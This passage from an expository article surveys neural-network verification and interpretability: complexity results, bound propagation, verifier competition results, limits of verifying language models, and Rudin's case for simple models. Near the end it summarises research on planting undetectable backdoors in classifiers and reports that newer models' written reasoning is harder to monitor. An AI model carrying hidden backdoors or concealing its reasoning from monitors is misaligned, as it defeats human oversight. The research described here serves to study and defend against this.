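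Their proof for the smallest change uses a classic problem called vertex cover. Suppose a city wants to post guards at junctions so that every street has a guard on at least one end. A network with one input per junction can output 1 when every street is guarded and 0 otherwise. With no guards posted, it outputs 0, and the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip the output is the smallest number of guards that can cover every street. Three streets in a triangle need two guards, but no known algorithm finds the smallest number quickly for every map.

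Adding a guard never leaves a guarded street unguarded, so this network's output, like the braking distance, can only move in one direction as guards are added. The corner argument therefore still works for some questions. Computing the output with a guard at every junction shows whether it can ever be 1, but not the smallest number of guards needed. Even a model with a simple structure can be easy to check for one property and hard to check for another.

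The results describe the worst case within a whole class of models, so a particular network may be easy. The three-unit network has only positive weights, so its output never falls as speed rises, and one run at 30 m/s proves that the output stays at or below 65.7 m for all lower speeds. The hard cases don't need many layers, since all of Barceló and colleagues' hardness results for networks hold for some small, fixed number of layers. However, a finer analysis shows that the smallest-change query is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, if the precision of the weights is limited and a further assumption from complexity theory holds.

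### Hard questions about transparent models

The table also shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision diagrams and even for plain decision trees, although people usually consider both interpretable. Checking one candidate set is quick, but there can be a huge number of candidates. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least 15 of its 30 inputs are 1, and all 30 are 1. Any 15 inputs are then a smallest sufficient reason, and there are about 155 million ways to choose them.

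Counting completions is #P-complete for both perceptrons and networks. For perceptrons, the task includes counting how many selections from a list of items stay within a weight limit. But Barceló and colleagues show that the count for a perceptron is easy to approximate, and easy to compute exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Neither is true of networks, under standard assumptions.

Linear models lose more of their advantage when the question concerns every decision at once. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask whether a set of inputs determines the output, whatever values those inputs take. This problem is coNP-complete for perceptrons but in P for decision trees. Suppose a perceptron has whole-number weights and threshold T, and one input has weight 1. That input makes a difference only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T − 1.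 Checking whether any do is the subset-sum problem, which is hard even though the largest possible sum is easy to find. For a tree, we only need to compare pairs of leaves, looking for two that agree on the chosen inputs but have different outputs.

Allowing exceptions doesn't always make the search easier. If a set of inputs only has to preserve the output with, say, 90% probability, fixing another input can lower that probability. Suppose the output is 1 unless x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the input is (1, 1). With nothing fixed, a random input gives the same output 75% of the time. Fixing x₁ at 1 reduces this to 50%. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that this drop can't happen when the probability is averaged over all decisions. They use this result to find, in polynomial time, sets for a decision tree from which no input can be removed. The same task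 is NP-hard for a single decision.

Rules in plain language can be hard to check as well. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules with a default for cases no rule covers. Each rule is easy to read, but deciding whether the rules cover every case is coNP-complete. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) find that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees. They trace many such results to the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same output.

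### Combining simple models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, often by majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares ensembles of trees with ensembles of linear models. Checking a sufficient reason, finding the smallest change and counting completions all remain solvable in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed, but are intractable with as few as two linear models.

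An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the inputs that reach a given combination of leaves again form a box, possibly an empty one. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees have 10²⁰⁰, too many to check this way. The number of trees appears in the exponent of the running time, and the paper gives evidence that no algorithm can avoid this. It therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

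Suppose one linear model votes yes when a weighted sum is at least T, and another votes yes when the same sum is at most T. Both vote yes only if the sum is exactly T, so finding an input that makes both vote yes is the subset-sum problem again. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is a partial exception to the contrast, because it is NP-hard even for one tree. Five linear models are enough to make it as hard as it is for neural networks.

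Restricting the structure of an ensemble can make it easy to verify again. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same input feature are far apart. Checking robustness is NP-complete for ordinary tree ensembles, but an algorithm can analyse the trees in a large-spread ensemble largely separately, so the check takes little longer than reading through the ensemble.

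Additive models lie between linear models and general networks. The output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The rule for linear models also applies to additive models, since the largest output is b plus the largest value of each fᵢ. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this makes sufficient reasons easy to check when the components are smooth curves made of short polynomials, because a computer can calculate their extremes directly. If each component is itself a neural network with a continuous input, finding its extremes can be hard, and the check is coNP-complete. When each input has only a few possible values, a computer can avoid this difficulty by trying them all.

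Neural components are nevertheless much easier to verify than one large network. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a network verifier to bound how far each component could move the output towards a different decision. They rank the inputs by these bounds and find a smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for the decision. The number of further checks this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas the standard method for a general network may need a check for every possible set of inputs. On one credit dataset, the new method's explanations averaged 3.8 inputs and took 133 seconds. Removing inputs one at a time in their listed order left an average of 12.4 and took 474 seconds.

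In the same experiments, the team tried replacing each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations then took only 5 to 7 seconds to compute, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on another. Even though each component had only one input, the samples had missed dips between the points.

Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a risk that arises only when two inputs are both high. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing interactions can remove the advantage additive models have. Finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as it is for general networks, even if each component depends on at most a small, fixed number of inputs.

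The simple rule fails in their example, where two components share the input x₂. They contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1, so the total is always 1. Adding the minimum of each component gives −4, because that calculation uses two different values of x₂ at once. As with the correlated inputs, the lower bound is correct but loose.

If few components share inputs, an algorithm can merge those that do into small groups, so that no two groups share an input, and then add up the minimum of each group. Refaeli and colleagues found smaller explanations with this method than with step-by-step removal on all nine datasets they tested. On a German credit dataset, the explanations contained 31% of the inputs on average, compared with 66% for removal in the listed order. The method worked poorly on a bike-rental dataset when components could depend on four inputs, because the merged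 groups grew large.

### Easy to query and easy to understand

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if a query is easier to answer for it. They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people. They also acknowledge that the comparison depends on the choice of queries and considers only the worst case. By their measure, neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall, because each class has some query that is easier to answer for it than for the other.

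The measure also ignores what the inputs mean. Replacing their names with column numbers makes a model less decomposable in Lipton's sense, but leaves every query as hard to compute as before. Size also affects people and computers differently. A computer can easily process a decision tree with 10,000 leaves, which is far too large for a person to follow. Conversely, anyone can understand the rule "every street has a guard at one end", but its smallest-change query is NP-complete.

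The complexity results are better evidence about verification than about understanding. A linear model is easy to bound over a box, even if its weights are unexplained, because its form shows where the extremes are. A set of rules can be readable and still be hard to check, since the form of the rules doesn't show where a gap might be.

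## Verifying a neural network without understanding it

The form of a neural network rarely shows where its output is largest. But a computer can use the weights to prove statements about every input in a range, even if nobody knows what the weights mean. Barceló and colleagues' hardness results don't rule this out, because many networks are easier to verify than the worst case.

### A proof by hand

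Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), for x from −1 to 1.

Suppose the specification requires the output to stay between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does the first unit's output. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove either half of the specification. The output cannot actually reach −1, because x would have to be −1 in the first unit and 1 in the second.

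Splitting the range at x = 0 gives tighter bounds. On the left half, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so f lies in [0, 1]. On the right half, the first unit's output lies in [1, 2] and the second's in [0, 1], so f lies in [0, 2]. The lower bound is 0 on both halves, which proves that f is never negative.

The upper bound on the right half is still 2. Cutting that half into n equal pieces lowers the bound to 1 + 1/n, which is 1.001 for a thousand pieces and never reaches 1. Proving a bound of 1 requires using the fact that both units receive the same x. On the right half, neither unit changes its input, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. This proves that f never exceeds 1.

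None of these steps requires any idea of what the network is for.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation extends this calculation to larger networks, one layer at a time. The simplest version uses only intervals. It is fast, but it ignores how the values of units that share inputs depend on each other, so the bounds can get looser with each layer.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an extreme example. A network's internal state is a point in the plane. Each step turns the point by 45° around the origin, reduces its distance from the origin by 15%, and adds a disturbance proportional to a small number ε. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from the origin. Interval arithmetic encloses the possible states in an upright square, and each time that square turns, it needs a larger upright square around it. The calculated square eventually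 grows by about 20% per step, and after 50 steps it extends almost 23,000ε in each direction. A disc needs no extra room when it turns, so bounds that use discs stay within 4.7ε.

Other methods keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope is a set in which every quantity is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns. On the right half of the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. The two units output 1.5 + 0.5e and 0.5 + 0.5e, so subtracting one from the other cancels e. The number of unknowns grows in a large network, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that limiting this number makes the calculation faster but less precise.

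Linear bounds are another option. Call a ReLU undecided if its input z can be either negative or positive, say from l < 0 to u > 0. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the first unit is decided, because x + 1 is never negative, so it simply outputs x + 1. The second unit is undecided over the whole range, and its output lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting these bounds gives

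(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never negative. The right side can reach 2 if α is 0, but it is exactly 1 if α is 1. Linear bounds with α set to 1 therefore prove the whole specification without splitting. In a large network, a verifier has to choose a slope for every undecided unit, and some verifiers improve these slopes step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

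### Branch and bound

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. It picks an undecided ReLU and considers the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten, and other units may become decided too. The verifier drops a case once the bounds prove that the specification holds there, and splits it again if they don't. It stops early if it finds an input that violates the specification.

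In the worst case, every split doubles the number of cases, so n undecided units lead to 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, 50 give about 10¹⁵, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Computation time therefore depends less on the total number of units than on how many remain undecided, and a narrow range of inputs usually leaves fewer undecided.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that useful proofs are still possible. At the time, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex looks for a counterexample using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations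 one by one, and only occasionally splits a unit into two cases. Many units need neither repair nor splitting.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs either a turn or "no conflict", which means the aircraft should stay on course. The team proved, for example, that a network always outputs "no conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They didn't need to explain how the network chooses between a left turn and a right turn.

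### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition has compared verifiers on the same networks and specifications since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The entrants voted on which sets of problems to include, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the tool would do on neural networks in general.

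The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easy networks to verify. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of less than two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks lack some of the properties specified for them.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. It solved only 123 of 200 problems about two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as products of two quantities that both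 depend on the input. The 200 problems were also harder because the team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed them, left out any that a basic method could easily prove.

The most common specification for image classifiers is robustness to small changes. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose each number may change by at most 2, which researchers write as 2/255. One photograph then has up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, altered versions. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no such change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give results for two networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph:

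| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Researchers had trained both networks to be easier to verify by including interval bounds in the error that training reduces. Even so, for about 11% of the photographs, the standard network labels the original correctly but mislabels an altered version.

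The wider network seems less robust, but the timeouts make this uncertain. If the property held in every case that timed out, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of the photographs and the standard one on 72.6%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

Memory is another constraint. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard programs for bound propagation must fit all their matrices on one GPU. The paper adapts two techniques used to train large models to spread the matrices over several GPUs.

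### Errors in the verifiers

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Bound propagation is sound in theory, but the programs that implement it can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955.

The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The developer of the tool with 955 errors blames its poor result partly on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, is unsound by design. It samples the network's outputs and reports a proof if the range it finds excludes a violation.

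A counterexample is much easier to check than a claimed proof, since anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The α,β-CROWN team had removed most problems with counterexamples when it assembled this set, so the set offers little chance to catch a false proof. To test for such errors, the competition includes artificial problems whose answers the organisers know in advance or whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find.

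The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Its test results are good evidence that it works, but they do not prove that the program is sound.

Rounding creates a further gap, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a network in use rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Xie and Alanwar state that their proofs apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed version with 32-bit numbers. The competition's organisers ran into the same problem with counterexamples close to the boundary of a specification, which can be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

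### Attempts on language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text up to a chosen length, which is infeasible even for short texts.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A verifier that can use the model's weights can also check a region in the space of embeddings, which can cover many texts at once. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use regions that contain the embeddings of each word's synonyms to bound how far the layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, differ from simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. Verifiers can't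 yet carry such a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new region for each layer. Their results are therefore separate proofs about layers and don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

Other attempts on GPT-2 are similarly limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Its tests on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) cover only the first two of 12 layers and five text samples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour at the scale of GPT-2, closing a quotation mark, for a declared set of prompts. The researchers verified a circuit they had constructed, not the mechanism that GPT-2 learned. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT, released *ZonoGPT*, which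 works towards a set representation for verifying large GPT models.

Long texts are a separate difficulty, because most methods need more computation as the text grows. Xie and Alanwar avoid this for some networks that read one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. Their proofs can cover any number of repetitions of a passage, with different small changes in each copy, and the computation needed doesn't depend on the number of repetitions. Their experiments use small models with two layers.

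These results are far from covering the models people use. Even an open-weight model with 8 billion weights is about 65 times as large as the smallest GPT-2.

### The specification gap

A faster verifier would still need a specification. Robustness around a photograph is easy to specify. The network must give the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most 2/255. A specification for "recognises pedestrians" would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixels, because the definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

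Robustness is only a partial substitute. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, so the specification must also include the right labels, which come from photographs that people have labelled. Robustness also cannot hold around every possible image. It takes at most 128 steps, each changing pixel values by at most 2/255, to turn any image into any other, so if no step changed the label, all images would have the same one. The proofs therefore cover small regions around chosen photographs, and the next picture from a car's camera will almost certainly lie outside them.

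The gap is smaller when the inputs have a physical meaning. The inputs of the ACAS Xu networks are quantities such as distances and speeds, so "the intruder is far away" translates directly into a range of numbers. People still have to decide whether that range is right, as the Airbus rule for detecting a landing showed.

Several of the competition's benchmarks are designed to give specifications for images a physical meaning. In one, a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image. The researchers connect it to a second network, which generates the image from a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The specification can then require the estimate to be close to the distance used to generate the image. However, the proof covers only generated images, and validation is needed to find out whether real images look like them. Another benchmark uses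 real indoor scenes to check whether a label stays the same when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The same difficulty arises with text. The safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generate paraphrases of a question, convert them into lists of 30 numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The classifier meets the specification if it assigns every point in the box to the right class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the benchmark's 1,080 boxes, which also cover medical questions, and found counterexamples for the other 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. A proof may also fail to cover a paraphrase that nobody thought of, because it can lie outside the box.

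People may not agree on how a general language model should behave. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be mistakes, but a different word can also justify a different continuation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can often state exactly what they want to prove. They can also write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

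Suppose an AI model wrote a Lean proof of 17 million lines. A computer could check all of it, but a person would need more than five years to read it at ten seconds per line without a break.

When a neural network writes a proof in Lean, a proof checker, Lean accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A mistake anywhere in the proof makes the check fail, so it doesn't matter how the network found the proof or whether anyone can explain its weights. People still have to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so experts can read it carefully even if they never read the proof.

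A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer as well, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At the same pace, a person could read this version in about 26 eight-hour working days. Mathematicians don't need to read it to know that the hypothesis is true, but doing so might help them understand why.

This success applies to one output of Claude, not to Claude itself, so the next proof needs its own check. Most of what people ask a language model for, such as advice or a summary, has no exact specification to check against.

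Verifiers for neural networks could use the same division of labour, with a complicated program searching for a proof and a simple one checking it. To prove that f(x) never exceeds 1 in the two-unit example, the search program would only need to output the slope α = 1. The checker would confirm that max(0, x) is never less than x and then do one subtraction. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The proofs would show whether ACT's 200 answers are right and make it less important who or what wrote Vibecheck.

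### Limits of principle and limits of cost

Some properties are impossible to verify in general, and others just take too long. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns the first kind. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Given any program A, we could write a program B that first runs A and then, if A ever finishes, behaves like a program with the property. By testing B for the property, we could find out whether A ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. (If a program that never finishes has the property itself, B should end by behaving like a program that lacks it.)

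The theorem covers arbitrary programs, which can run forever and use unlimited memory, but a single ReLU network always finishes after a fixed number of operations. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units, and it is linear within each. If the specification consists of linear inequalities, a computer can check each combination for a violation by solving a linear program, so it can always determine whether the network meets the specification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such verifier, PyRAT, which always reaches a true or false answer for ReLU networks if it has enough time. The timeouts on CIFAR-10 are therefore due to limited computing time.

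Rice's theorem may become relevant if a network is part of a larger system. A language model that writes and runs its own programs, with no limit on memory or time, can do anything a program can. With limits on steps and memory, questions about its behavior are decidable again, although answering them may take more computation than is feasible.

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a limit in principle, even for single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million random digits has high complexity, because there is almost certainly no much shorter program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the safety policy together as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the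 policy. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements, and a computer can list its proofs one after another.

The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large n, such a verifier can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a short program could go through all the proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x in it. This program needs only the list of rules and n, so its length grows roughly with the number of digits in n. For large n, it is shorter than n. The program would then be a description of x shorter than n, which contradicts the statement that the verifier proved.

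This argument is valid, and Gregory Chaitin used the same idea in 1974 to show that formal theories can't prove high complexity. Hasan concludes from it that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow, because certifying a case requires a proof of P(x), not of K(x) > n. Suppose the policy forbids a car to go faster than 20 m/s, the input is an image of random noise, and the output is 15 m/s. The noise makes the complexity of x very high, but the verifier can prove compliance with a single comparison, 15 ≤ 20, even though it can't prove that the image is complex.

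More generally, if a program can check whether an output complies with a policy, the record of that check is a proof of P(x), however complex x is. Hasan's paper recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which works only if such proofs exist in the fixed checker's theory. If the policy refers to an unlimited future, as in "this program will never stop", some true cases may have no proof. This already follows from Gödel's and Turing's results and doesn't depend on how complex the individual cases are.

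Testing can also miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it. With a secret key, they can then slightly alter any input to get the output they want. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish this classifier from one trained without a backdoor by testing it. For certain kinds of model, this is true even for someone with full access to the weights.

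An unlimited search would find the backdoor, so this limit is also computational. But we can't expect faster verifiers to overcome it as they did for ACAS Xu, because a method that efficiently found every such backdoor would also break the cryptography. A sound verifier will never prove that a classifier with a backdoor is robust to these small changes, but it may run out of time, as it also does on many networks without backdoors.

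## Simple models by design and explanations added afterwards

A prisoner may want to know why a computer program rated them likely to be arrested again, and the program's designers may want to know whether the reason was a bad one. A proof that a network's output stays within a limit doesn't help either of them. Designers who want reasons can either train a model that people can follow or train an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards, often by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

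### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against added explanations when a decision can seriously harm someone. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation that always agreed with the opaque model could replace it, so nobody would need the opaque model.
2. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model is sometimes wrong, so people can't rely on it.
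3. For many problems, a simple model is as accurate as an opaque one.
4. People should therefore use the simple model for high-stakes decisions.

If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten. Anyone who can run both the model and the explanation will notice when their outputs differ. An explanation that matches the model's output but gives the wrong reason for it is harder to detect.

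Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested after their release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. A linear model can't follow a curved dependence on age, but it can make up some of the difference by giving weight to race, which is correlated with age in these data. (This doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair, since a model that never sees race can still give different groups different scores.)

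### A rule list and a proprietary score

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules and a default:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

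On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar accuracy, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't. The comparison is qualitative, and it doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

The list is easy to criticise because anyone can work out its consequences. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for the same man a year later if his record is unchanged. Readers can also see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, and many judges may not know that they have to allow for it themselves.

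A short list also leaves less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

A computer found the list with an algorithm called CORELS, which minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules).

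If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS proved in under a minute that no other list in its search had a lower total. The proof concerns the training data, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on future prisoners.

COMPAS is a weak test of whether simple models are as accurate as complicated ones. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company didn't keep it secret. Rudin cites better evidence from studies that compared standard machine learning with interpretable methods for predicting repeat offences. These studies found the two about equally accurate for many types of crime and many definitions of reoffending.

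### Does a simple model cost accuracy?

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to interpret, such as age or debt. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them, which was easier with simple models. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

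Rudin argues that such results occur because limited data can't single out one best model. Many different models then have nearly the same accuracy, and the larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This makes it plausible that an accurate simple model exists for a given problem but doesn't prove it, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means almost nothing and a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to those of a known clay-colored sparrow and add up weighted similarity scores. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. They are only partly interpretable, because although a person can see that the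 network scored two heads as similar, the score comes from a deep network.

More recent work on images also gives little sign of a trade-off. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. Cammarata finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret when the network has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn, and the gain in interpretability was accidental. This fits *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which found no correlation between how well six image networks performed and how well people could interpret them. Both results are about individual parts of networks, and neither produces a classifier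 that a person could work through.

Nobody has a rule list or a short formula that can do what a language model does. Simplicity reduces performance even on the narrower task of detecting harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected single neurons in open-weight models and used them as detectors. These usually worked better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

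Language models can also write out their reasoning, but better models may need to write less of it. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

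Rudin's conclusion is therefore well supported for courts and lenders that use tabular data, but poorly supported for tasks that need a language model. Rudin proposes two laws. The first would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. The second, which is weaker, would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker law would have the advantage of testing in each case whether interpretable methods are as accurate as opaque ones.

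### Explanations that come with a proof

Only explanations that imitate the whole model have to be either redundant or unreliable. An explanation of a single decision can be exactly right without replacing the model. Suppose a verifier proves that an applicant's income and debt are enough for a network to reject them, whatever the other inputs are. The explanation then holds for every applicant with that income and debt, but the network is still needed for applicants with a different income or debt.

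For image classifiers, researchers usually prove a weaker guarantee, in which pixels outside the explanation can change only by a small amount ε. An algorithm goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the label could change if that pixel varied along with those already left out of the explanation. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the algorithm leaves the pixel out too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

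This method works poorly on large networks because the usual algorithm also adds every pixel left undecided by a timeout to the explanation. For one classifier of handwritten digits with about 230,000 ReLUs, the explanation covered so much of the image that it was useless. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) puts the undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later checks. The pixels with counterexamples then covered only a small part of the digit, and changing them suggested a recognisable change in its shape.

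Some mistakes also matter more than others, so *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose a dangerous confusion, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The method ranks the pixels by how much they affect that confusion. It then looks for the largest group at the top of the ranking that can change by up to ε while the network provably still scores "stop" above "60".

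If the verifier is sound, these explanations can't be wrong, but they contain little information because they identify pixels without describing what the network does with them. Rudin makes the same complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. In one example, a photograph of a dog has almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

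Even a rough explanation can expose a mistake. Rudin mentions a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin accepts that an added explanation would have revealed this. The explanation doesn't have to be right everywhere to do this, because the designers can check the suspicion, for example by covering the word and running the network again.

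### Plausible explanations of random networks

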